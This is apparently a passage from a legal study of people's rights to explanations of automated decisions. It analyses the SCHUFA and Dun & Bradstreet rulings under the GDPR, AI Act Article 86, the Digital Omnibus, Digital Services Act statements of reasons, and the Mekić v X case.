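The *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 gave the EU's highest court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her, and she asked the company what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

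If only the bank's refusal of the loan had counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The CJEU (2023) avoided this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores.

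The CJEU's ruling is nearly the opposite of the Australian ruling in *Pintarich*, where an official letter did not count as a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. The CJEU looked at the effect on the person, so a number can be a decision even if the company that produced it never considered whether the person should get a loan. This protects people better against automated systems, since an organisation cannot avoid its obligations by pointing out that nobody thought about the case.

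The ruling could also apply to public bodies. Ms Tramp, the invented kiosk owner, received a refusal signed by an official who had followed an AI program's opinion. If the authority hardly ever departs from such opinions, she could argue that the opinion is itself an Article 22 decision. But the court relied partly on the fact that three parties were involved, one of which had the information while another refused the loan. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one authority both runs the program and signs the letter. She might then do better to argue that the official's signature was a formality.

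The CJEU also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. A controller can therefore make such a decision only if one of the exceptions applies. The equivalent question in administrative law is whether the authority had the power to decide in this way, and it comes before any question about reasons. If no legislation authorised the office in Case B to refuse claims automatically, and neither of the other exceptions applied, the refusal would be unlawful however well the notice explained it.

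Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards. The court held that these include the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The article itself lists those rights only for decisions based on contract or consent. The legislation must also require appropriate statistical methods, measures to minimise errors, and protection against discrimination. Courts examine some of the same matters when they review a decision for rationality. Idaho's budget tool, which relied on poor data, would have had trouble meeting these requirements.

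### Dun & Bradstreet: the €10 phone contract

*SCHUFA* established who must provide the information but did not settle how much they must provide. That question arose in an Austrian case. A woman known as CK wanted to take out or renew a mobile phone contract for €10 a month, but the operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

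CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court held that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

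The ruling became final, but the company sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, saying the company had already done enough. She then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide what the company must disclose and appointed an expert. According to the expert, the company would have to give CK at least the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. It would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

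The information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. This gave the Vienna court a particular reason to want checks, because the right to receive information is, it reasoned, useless if a company may send inaccurate information. The court referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answered on 27 February 2025.

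In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced. Its reasoning was close to that of Selbst and Powles. The main purpose of the information is to let a person express her view and contest the decision, and she cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 supported this reading, although it could not have created the right on its own.

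Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" correspond to the public-law test of genuineness. The GDPR rule addresses genuineness more directly than the courts' rules on timing do, because an explanation of some other procedure breaches it even if the controller sends it promptly. However, a controller usually writes an Article 15 answer only after the decision, when someone asks for it, so the person needs some way to check that the answer matches the procedure used.

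The ruling gives CK limited help in verifying the information she receives. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to do so. The CJEU answered that she can check whether her personal data are correct through the general right of access, a separate part of Article 15. It did not adopt the expert's list or give her a general right to rerun the calculation.

Under paragraph 59, a controller must describe the procedure so that the person understands which of her data it used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, adds that she must understand how the controller used them. A controller does not comply by just sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

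This resembles the clarity test in *Porter* and *Sytraval*. Idaho's budget notices, for example, gave a full calculation but explained too little. But paragraph 59 concerns what is sufficient for the individual. A formula can still be valuable to an expert or an outside organisation, as the Spanish litigation over the BOSCO code showed. Companies should not read the paragraph as permission to keep formulas from everyone.

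In paragraph 62, the judges said that the national court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They presented this only as a possibility for profiling of this type. This kind of explanation would also help Lord Bridge's refused developer, who needs to know whether another scheme would succeed.

The company must also explain the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. If the contradiction arose because CK never received the profile that the phone operator used, she can demand that profile, because a profile that a company generates about her is her personal data. Under paragraph 65, the company must also explain why the actual profiling gave a different result from the one it told her about.

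In public law, this is a question of whether the reasons fit the outcome. The information that CK received would fail step 4 of the check on reasons, because good credit is not a reason for a refusal on credit grounds. A court reviewing a public authority would then probably set the refusal aside and order a new decision, but paragraph 65 requires only an explanation. The credit agency could therefore comply fully and CK could still have no phone contract, though she would have a much better basis for contesting the assessment.

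Austrian law generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The procedure would have helped in the disputes over Idaho's scoring booklet and the Dutch SyRI model. But the person affected may still not see the disputed information herself. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, calls the procedure a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how a credit agency weighs their data. An authority that examines a model also needs staff who can understand it.

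The ruling resolves most of the 2017 debate in favour of Selbst and Powles. But Wachter and her colleagues were right that the protection has gaps, because a decision with real human involvement may fall outside Article 22. The right also works slowly in practice. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

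### What a counterfactual can hide

The kind of explanation in paragraph 62 is called a *counterfactual explanation*. It states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted the idea with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 a year that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000. This gives her information she can use without requiring the bank to reveal its model.

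To find a counterfactual, a program starts with the person's data *x* and searches for altered data *x′* that are as similar as possible but get the other result. In simplified form, it looks for the *x′* that makes

*d*(*x*, *x′*) as small as possible, given that *f*(*x′*) = approve.

Here *f* is the decision system and *d* measures how different two sets of data are. Someone has to choose *d* and which parts of the data the program may alter.

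In Case B, the office could write:

> You would have qualified if your income had been €400 lower.

This is true, because €1,800 less €400 is €1,400, which is not above the limit, but it is seriously misleading. The applicant would conclude that she earns too much. To follow the implied advice, she would have to give up €200 of each wage payment, even though her monthly wage is already €500 below the limit. The sentence changes only the amount of her income, when the error is in how the office counted it.

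Assume again that the assessment period ran from 1 to 31 March. The office could just as truthfully have written:

> You would have qualified if your employer had paid your first wage on 28 February instead of 1 March.

The system would then have counted one payment of €900. This shows that the refusal depended on when she was paid, not on how much she earns. A statement that the office counted wages from 1 March and 29 March would show the same thing without a counterfactual.

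The choice of *d* determines which of the two sentences a program produces. Suppose the designers treat a change of €100 as equal to moving a payment by one day. The lower income then has a distance of 4 and the earlier payday a distance of 1, so the program reports the payday. If they treat €1,000 as equal to one day, the distances are 0.4 and 1, and the program reports the income. If the program can alter only the monthly total, it cannot find the payday. These design choices determine whether the applicant discovers the error, though they do not change the decision or make either sentence false.

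A third sentence would help her lawyer most: "You would have qualified if we had counted wages in the month you earned them." It changes the rule instead of the facts. A program that searches for altered data will not produce it, because the rule is part of *f*, which stays the same. The usual counterfactuals therefore rest on the legal premise that someone in her position most needs to dispute.

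The same thing happens in Case A, where removing the slur lowers the post's score from 0.83 to 0.05 in the invented scores used earlier. "We would have kept your post up if you had left the word out" is accurate, but it suggests that the user should have left it out, even though the platform's rule allowed her to quote it.

The sentence about €400 probably does not satisfy the GDPR on its own. Paragraph 61 requires the controller to show which data it used, and the system in Case B used two payments with their dates. A controller could cite paragraph 62, which refers to variations in the data, but read together, the paragraphs support a counterfactual about the payments and their dates, not one about a total that conceals them. The office should at least list the payments next to the total.

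Counterfactuals can also reveal a bad reason for a decision, even when the person cannot act on them. Górski gives the example of an applicant who would have got credit if he had been 50 or younger. He cannot become younger, but he now has evidence of age discrimination. The expert named address and sex as examples of data that could have gone into CK's assessment. If a different address or sex would have changed her result, she might have learned something similar. A program meant to reveal bad reasons should therefore also include changes that people cannot make, although the changes they can make are the most useful to someone who simply wants the loan.

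### Does the law need explanations or justifications?

The CJEU called its right a right to an explanation. In August 2026, Górski argued that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give people. Methods such as LIME and SHAP help developers find faults in a model, but in his view a consumer can do little with the information that her age contributed 40 per cent to a rejection. In studies he cites, including his own, even lawyers did not know how to interpret text in which software had highlighted the passages most relevant to its classification. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a company produces such material and claims to have complied with the law, but the person understands no more than before.

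Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Like Slosser, he sees no use in an account of what went on in the decision-maker's brain. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided the case. He thinks a bank that refuses credit should likewise have to give the relevant facts, the applicable legal and contractual rules and an argument connecting them, even if a credit agency supplied the score. His distinction matches the one between explanation and justification in administrative law, and he is right that a list of weights cannot replace a reason.

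The best reply is that a justification is worth having only if someone can check that it is the real one. A judge's written reasons carry weight because she had a duty to decide on those grounds and could have decided otherwise. When a classifier produces the result, nobody had reasons for it at the time. If an employee or a language model then writes a persuasive argument for the result, the person affected receives the kind of after-the-fact reasons that the courts rejected in *Chenery* and *Ermakov*. Górski partly concedes the problem, accepting that a language model could write a convincing justification that contains false statements. He suggests adding a layer of logical rules that capture how the system works, which would itself be a form of explanation.

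*Dun & Bradstreet* supports the reply. The statement "We refused the contract because your credit was insufficient" has the form of a justification, with a standard and a finding. CK could challenge it only because it did not match the score she had received, and she can find out what went wrong only if the company describes the assessment it actually used. Similarly, a lender that discriminates by age will not mention age in its justification, so someone has to examine the model to discover it.

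The notice to the person should justify the decision in terms of the rule. The organisation should also keep a technical explanation, so that an expert, authority or court can check the notice against it. In Case B, one document can serve both purposes, because the dates and the counting rule are both the calculation and the grounds for the decision. In Case A, the platform has a technical explanation but no justification.

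### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation, which legislators added late in the drafting. Article 86, which Górski reproduces in full, applies when an organisation using certain high-risk AI systems (a "deployer") bases a decision on their output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

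This right improves on the GDPR mainly by covering decisions that are not solely automated. A referee who signs a draft written by a language model, or an official who follows an AI recommendation, may therefore owe an explanation even if they played a real part in the decision. The second part of the right is also closer to a duty to give reasons, because it concerns the decision and not just the system.

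Article 86 is narrow, however, and covers neither case. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, but the program in Case B only carries out rules written by people, and the Act's recitals exclude such software from the definition of "AI system". Case A is left out because content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover consumer credit scoring, where a 2023 directive entitles borrowers to a comprehensible explanation whenever automated processing is involved in assessing them.

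Under the original AI Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments with one part for the AI Act and another for the GDPR and other laws. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) dates the provisional agreement on the AI part to 7 May 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the member states gave final approval in late June.

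The Commission proposed to postpone the chapter of the AI Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets the main duties for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. If the final amendments kept that structure, the right to an explanation has applied since August, but the rules that define which systems it covers do not yet apply. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and an applicant could answer that the list of high-risk systems is already in the Act. Until a court resolves this, someone refused a benefit would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

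### The proposed changes to Article 22

The other part of the Omnibus has moved more slowly. The proposal is dated 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It also wanted to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

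EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change in wording might matter less than it seems, because an organisation would still have to fit within one of the three exceptions. The change to the contract exception is more significant. At present, a customer in CK's position can argue that a phone company could have had an employee look at her application. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, and she would depend more on the explanation and her right to contest the result.

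The member states seemed unwilling to accept this. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft and the first of several revisions, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on AI training and cookies. It does not mention Article 22, so the rewrite may not have been abandoned. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Negotiations between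 the institutions can begin only after that. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law, as the CJEU interpreted it in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

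## What the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users

The AI Act's right to an explanation leaves out content moderation, and the GDPR covers Case A only if losing one post affects the user seriously enough. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers her situation directly. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to any user it restricts, even if the user doesn't ask for one and whether a person or a program made the decision.

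### Which restrictions need reasons

Under the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, a host owes a user a statement of reasons when it limits the visibility of a particular item, restricts payments, suspends or ends all or part of its service to the user, or suspends or closes the account. Limiting visibility includes removing a post or *demoting* it (leaving it up but showing it to fewer people). Recital 55 adds "shadow banning", where a platform hides a user from others without the user's knowledge. This breaches Article 17 from the first day, because the statement is due by the date the restriction begins.

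The duty to give reasons applies only if the platform acts because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. If a recommendation algorithm shows a post to few people because it predicts that few would enjoy it, the platform does not have to give the author reasons, although the author may lose as many readers as if the platform had demoted the post for a violation. An outsider can rarely tell which of these happened.

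The platform need not send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if a public authority ordered it to act against illegal content, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. The spam exception is sensible because an explanation would mainly help the spammer, but the platform decides who is a spammer. Article 17 still covers a real person whom the software mistakes for a bot, but that person will probably receive no statement because the platform believes the exception applies.

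Small companies must also give reasons. The complaint procedures described below, however, apply only to online platforms, meaning services that make users' content public, and exempt micro and small enterprises. A cloud storage company that deletes a customer's file for breaking its terms must therefore give reasons, but the Act does not require it to handle a complaint.

### What a statement must contain

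Paragraph 3 sets the minimum contents, and paragraphs 2 and 4 add rules on timing and precision. Four of the seven requirements below correspond to what courts already demand of public bodies.

| Article 17 requirement | Closest public-law test |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | None, since courts assume that people know what the authority decided |
| The facts and circumstances relied on, including whether someone reported the content | Relevance, and genuineness because of the words "relied on" |
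| The use of automated means | None in the traditional tests |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Clarity, rationality and fit with the outcome |
| The ways to challenge the decision | None in the tests for adequate reasons |
| Enough precision for the user to challenge it (paragraph 4) | Clarity, as in *Porter* and *Sytraval* |
| Delivery by the date of the restriction (paragraph 2) | The rules against after-the-fact reasons |

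The first requirement exists because a platform, unlike a benefits office, can restrict someone without that person noticing. Territory matters because a post may be illegal in one country and lawful in another, so a platform may block it only where it is illegal.

The platform must also tell the user whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative. It may name the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary. Recital 54 gives the example of intellectual property, where a user can hardly respond without knowing whose rights she allegedly infringed.

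The requirement about grounds matters most in practice. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. For these decisions, a statement must cite the contractual ground and explain "why the information is considered to be incompatible with that ground". A statement that contained only "Hate speech, section 4" would lack the explanation, which has to connect the post to the rule, much as *State Farm* requires a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made. Article 17 therefore requires a justification, in the sense used in the first section.

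In Case A, that justification has to address the exception. The rule bans slurs unless someone quotes them to condemn them, so the platform must rule out the exception before it can apply the rule to a post. This holds even if Article 17 does not mention exceptions and the user has not yet argued the point, because the quotation marks and the sentence rejecting the word are already visible in the post.

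Paragraph 4 requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The better reading is that this only adjusts how much detail each part needs, since every statement must "at least" contain what paragraph 3 lists. On that reading, a platform could not leave out listed information by arguing that its classifier produces only a score and that nothing more specific is possible. If that argument worked, a platform could reduce its duty by buying a more opaque system. The CJEU refused to accept complexity as an excuse under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and a court might well apply the same reasoning here.

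Public law also has requirements that Article 17 lacks. A platform does not have to explain why it removed a post when a warning label might have been enough, or why it allowed a similar post last month. A Canadian authority would have to explain a departure from its established practice, and in more detail if the consequences were harsh.

### Does "automated means" include how the system reasoned?

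Under paragraph 3(c), a statement must include information on "the use made of automated means in taking the decision", and on whether automated means detected the content. These are separate facts, because software may find a post that a person then removes, or remove a post that a user reported. In Case A, "our software found your post and removed it" would cover both.

The wording of paragraph 3(c) does not seem to require more than information about the use of automation. The GDPR, by contrast, requires meaningful information about "the logic involved", and Recital 68 of the DSA itself states that people who see an online advert should get "meaningful explanations of the logic used" to select it for them. Legislators evidently could have asked for a system's logic in paragraph 3(c) too, but they did not.

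The platform may still have to disclose some of that logic under the other requirements. If it removed the post because the post scored 0.83, the score is one of the circumstances it relied on, which paragraph 3(b) covers. A platform may fear that publishing scores would help people reword abuse until it scores 0.79. It could reduce that risk by disclosing that it acted on the post's resemblance to labelled examples, without giving the number. Either way, the platform would still have to explain why the post breaks the rule, and the classifier does not provide that explanation.

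Article 15 of the Act separately requires platforms to publish reports with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. These indicators describe the tools in general. It would help the user in Case A to know how often the platform's classifier is wrong about quoted slurs, but nothing obliges the platform to tell her.

Even the narrow disclosure is useful to her. If she knows that no person read the post, she knows that nobody considered and rejected her condemnation of the word. Her complaint can then point out the condemnation without having to argue against a moderator's view of her sincerity.

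### Complaints, dispute bodies and courts

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The period starts on the day the platform informs the user of the decision in accordance with Article 17. If the platform sends nothing, the period should therefore not start, and a user could argue the same about a statement of reasons that omits most of the required contents.

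A complaint can achieve more than judicial review. If it contains sufficient grounds to show that the post was neither illegal nor against the terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The platform therefore has to consider whether its decision was right, a question that a court reviewing a public body would not normally decide. The platform must also send a "reasoned decision" on the complaint. The standard reply imagined earlier for Case A would probably not qualify, because it ignores the user's only objection.

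Recital 54 accepts that the first decision may be fully automatic. Under Article 20(6), however, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This still allows one employee to supervise a program that answers thousands of complaints, even if the employee reads none of them. Recital 58 is stronger, describing complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used". A court that took this recital seriously would ask the questions that arose about Nevada's referees, such as how much time reviewers had and how often they disagreed with the software.

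According to the European Commission, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through these internal systems by February 2026, and the platforms' own staff or systems had reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. People are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so this percentage is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body, either after an internal complaint or instead of one. A national regulator certifies these bodies after checking their expertise and their independence from platforms and users. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. A platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad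 faith.

The main weakness is that the bodies' decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage "in good faith", but they can refuse to restore a post after losing. In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Few people take a dispute that far. Internal appeals averaged about 41 million per half-year over two years, more than 20,000 for every dispute that reached one of these bodies. This ratio is rough because the two figures cover different sets of platforms.

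Users can also go to court at any stage. The Act leaves the procedure and most of the remedies to national law, which mattered a great deal in the first case about hidden restrictions.

### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, paid for a premium account on X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 he posted about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and linked to a news report on criticism of the plan. Two days later, other users told him they could no longer find his account. He emailed X and received an automatic reply that a specialist would review his request "soon".

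In January 2024, X's lawyers explained that an automated system for detecting child sexual exploitation had flagged the post and triggered a temporary restriction on his whole account. X had then reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction. Until then, his posts had not appeared in search results or in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

Mekić represented himself in the European small claims procedure. On 5 July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that X had breached Article 17. X had argued that it restricted an account, not "specific items of information", the phrase the article uses for visibility restrictions. The judge answered that hiding a whole account also hides each post on it.

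X relied on three messages as its statement of reasons. The automatic reply contained none of the required information, not even the fact that X had imposed a restriction. A message from November 2023 was far too general, because it described X's automated systems but not what they had done to Mekić. X also could not prove that he had received it. The lawyers' letter came closest to meeting the requirements, but it omitted the extent of the restriction and the ways to challenge it.

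X also argued that sending such statements would be disproportionate for a platform of its size. The judge replied that X had not substantiated this, and that large platforms have greater obligations under the Act. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, adds that Article 17 contains no general proportionality test. He had raised concerns about cost in earlier work, but considers them mostly theoretical while so many platforms fail to comply at all.

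Yet the breach had no consequences of its own. The judge refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from the missing statement. The judge also refused to order a proper statement, because Mekić had most of the information and had clearly been able to go to court. (The ruling rejects several claims, though Leerssen counts this as the only one that failed.) Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction. The award was for breach of contract, after the judge found that the term letting X withdraw features at any time was unfair. It therefore does not establish that a user can claim damages for a lack of reasons. X also had to give him a working point of contact.

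Public bodies face a more serious sanction for inadequate reasons, because under *Ermakov* and in EU law, courts can annul their decisions. Annulment would not have helped Mekić, since X had already lifted the restriction. But if late reasons remove the user's interest in a ruling, a platform can withhold reasons from everyone and then give them only to the few users who sue. A regulator's fine would deter this better than a series of claims for $1.87.

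Mekić had also made a request under the GDPR, and the same court ruled on it a day earlier, on 4 July. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X had to give him comprehensive information about the automated decision, including the factors considered. X also had to disclose any "reputation scores" and labels on his account, and to explain Guano, an internal system that records monitoring actions taken on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

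X supplied some information in August 2024, but MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10 per cent of his data and that X cited company secrets to justify the gaps. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) summarises the outcome by saying that trade secrets are "no carte blanche" to refuse such requests.

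The two rulings of July 2024 show that the DSA and the GDPR require different kinds of explanation. For the DSA claim, it was enough for Mekić to know which post had triggered which kind of detector. Under the GDPR, he was entitled to know what the detector had taken into account and how X had rated him. Users need the first kind of explanation within days in order to complain. The second kind might reveal, for example, that a low reputation score had made his account easier to restrict, but Mekić had to fight for it for two and a half years.

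Other users may never ask for reasons because they can't tell that they have been restricted. Leerssen points out that Mekić could prove his restriction by searching for his own name. Someone whose posts appear slightly less often in recommendations can't check this way, and would have to persuade a court that a fall in readers was a sanction. Leerssen therefore expects auditors, researchers and regulators to be more useful than lawsuits against the subtler restrictions. Private claims can still win substantial sums. Leerssen mentions Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who won about €27,000 from Meta over wrongful and undisclosed limits on his visibility. Those events predated the DSA, and the award rested on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

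### The complaints about Facebook and YouTube

Mekić received no statement at the time. A more common complaint is that the statement contains almost no information. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation in Berlin, filed a complaint about this on behalf of Irish users with Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters. It drew its evidence from the statements that the companies had submitted to the European Commission's public Transparency Database.

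Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* argues that Facebook cites the same contractual ground, section 3.2 of its terms, in every statement of reasons. That section prohibits anything "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory, or fraudulent" and also incorporates Facebook's other policies, so it covers practically every violation. In the field for explaining why the post broke the rule, Facebook writes only that the post was incompatible with the cited ground, so a user accused of fraud would get the same explanation as one accused of nudity.

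YouTube's statements are better because they name a particular policy. But Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited* shows that the explanation only summarises that policy, and that YouTube then repeats the summary word for word as the facts of the case. For hate speech, the text mentions slurs and adds that "limited exceptions are made for content with sufficient and appropriate context." The user in Case A would learn that an exception exists, which she would not learn from Facebook's text, but she still would not know whether anyone had applied it to her post.

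GFF draws on German legal commentaries to argue that a statement must identify which part of the content breaks the rule and explain why. On this reading, a platform that removed a satirical video as hate speech would have to point to the passage and explain what makes it hateful. The reading fits the text of paragraph 3(e) and is close to what Dyson J and the *Sytraval* judges required of public bodies.

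Meta and Google could reply that users may receive fuller notices in the app than the database shows. GFF anticipates this reply, arguing that such a difference would itself breach Article 24(5), which requires platforms to submit the statements themselves, without personal data. The argument is legally strong, but it does not establish which breach has occurred. This matters to users because, if the notices they receive are good, only researchers are missing out. A regulator could settle the question by asking both companies for a sample of the notices they sent.

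No decision on either complaint appears to be public as of December 2026.

### What Meta has promised

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, it announced its preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users who appealed could not explain why they disagreed or attach supporting evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Irish regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints, and that Meta denied any breach, pointing to changes it had already made.

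If the Commission was right, Meta's appeals process fell well short of Lord Reid's standard, because users could not give the company new information.

The case ended in a settlement. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, announces that Meta's promises are now legally binding and that the company has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the changes. Users who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. Most of the other changes help people who report illegal content. They will reach the form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and will no longer see a prompt urging them to consult a lawyer first.

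The reported commitments improve how users can respond to Meta, but none changes what Meta must write in a statement of reasons. In Case A, the user could now write that she quoted the slur to condemn it. But if the notice said only that she had broken the rules, she would have to guess that the quotation was the issue. Someone whose account Meta had closed over a year of posts might have no idea which posts to explain.

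The commitments also don't specify who will read what users write in the box. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to disclose who examines the evidence and what part automation plays. Article 20(6) already limits the role of automation, but a user who gets a standard reply cannot tell whether Meta has complied.

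The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case is not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it can open new proceedings. It currently has no proceedings open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes. The Commission is still investigating the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram, and Leerssen noted in 2024 that this investigation included compliance with Article 17(1). It seems the most likely to lead to a Commission decision on the duty to give reasons, though the decision would probably deal more with whether Meta told people about demotions at all than with how well it explained them.

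### A statement for Case A

The platform in Case A removed the post automatically, so it cannot truthfully use the notice suggested earlier, which states that the platform found nothing in the post that rejects the word. The statement below contains only what the platform knows. It assumes that the platform's terms let it take down likely hate speech until a moderator checks the post.

| Text of the statement | Part of Article 17 |
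|---|---|
| We removed your post of [date] today for all users in the EU. It will stay down until a moderator has checked it, by [date] at the latest. | Restriction, territory and duration |
| Nobody reported your post. Our software found it and removed it, and no person has read it yet. | Own initiative, and both uses of automated means |
| The software compares posts with examples that people have labelled as hate speech. Yours scored 0.83, and we act above 0.80. The main cause was the word in quotation marks in your second sentence. | Facts and circumstances relied on |
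| Section [number] of our terms lets us take down likely hate speech until a moderator has checked it. We did so because of the score. | Contractual ground, and why the post falls under it |
| Our rules allow people to quote a slur to condemn it. The software did not decide whether you were doing this. If you were, tell us here, and the moderator will read your explanation with the post. | Precision under paragraph 4 |
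| You can also complain to us free of charge within six months, take the dispute to a certified independent body [link], or go to court. | Redress |

This is adequate because of the term about likely hate speech. That term allows the platform to remove a post temporarily if it is probably hate speech, and a score can be evidence of that probability. But posts like hers must actually be likely to be hate speech. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 100 posts that scored 0.83 and put the slur in quotation marks broke the rules. A platform with those test results could not honestly call her post likely hate speech, and its own terms would not allow the removal.

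Without such a term, the platform can remove only posts that break the hate speech rule, so it must decide whether the exception applies before it acts. A person, or a language model given the rule and its exception, would have to read the post first, and would probably leave it up because of the sentence rejecting the slur. If a moderator misread the post, the platform could truthfully send the earlier notice, adding the details of the restriction, the use of software and the ways to complain. That notice would meet Article 17 even though the removal was wrong.

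## How statements of reasons work at platform scale

When the platform in Case A removes the post, it must give the user a statement of reasons and file one with the European Commission, which publishes it in the Transparency Database. The database opened in September 2023, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in its first 100 days. Brandes reports that the database's search page listed 4,703,188,975 statements from all platforms on 16 November 2026. The page drops statements after 180 days, so this is presumably a six-month total, or about 26 million restrictions a day.

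### What platforms file

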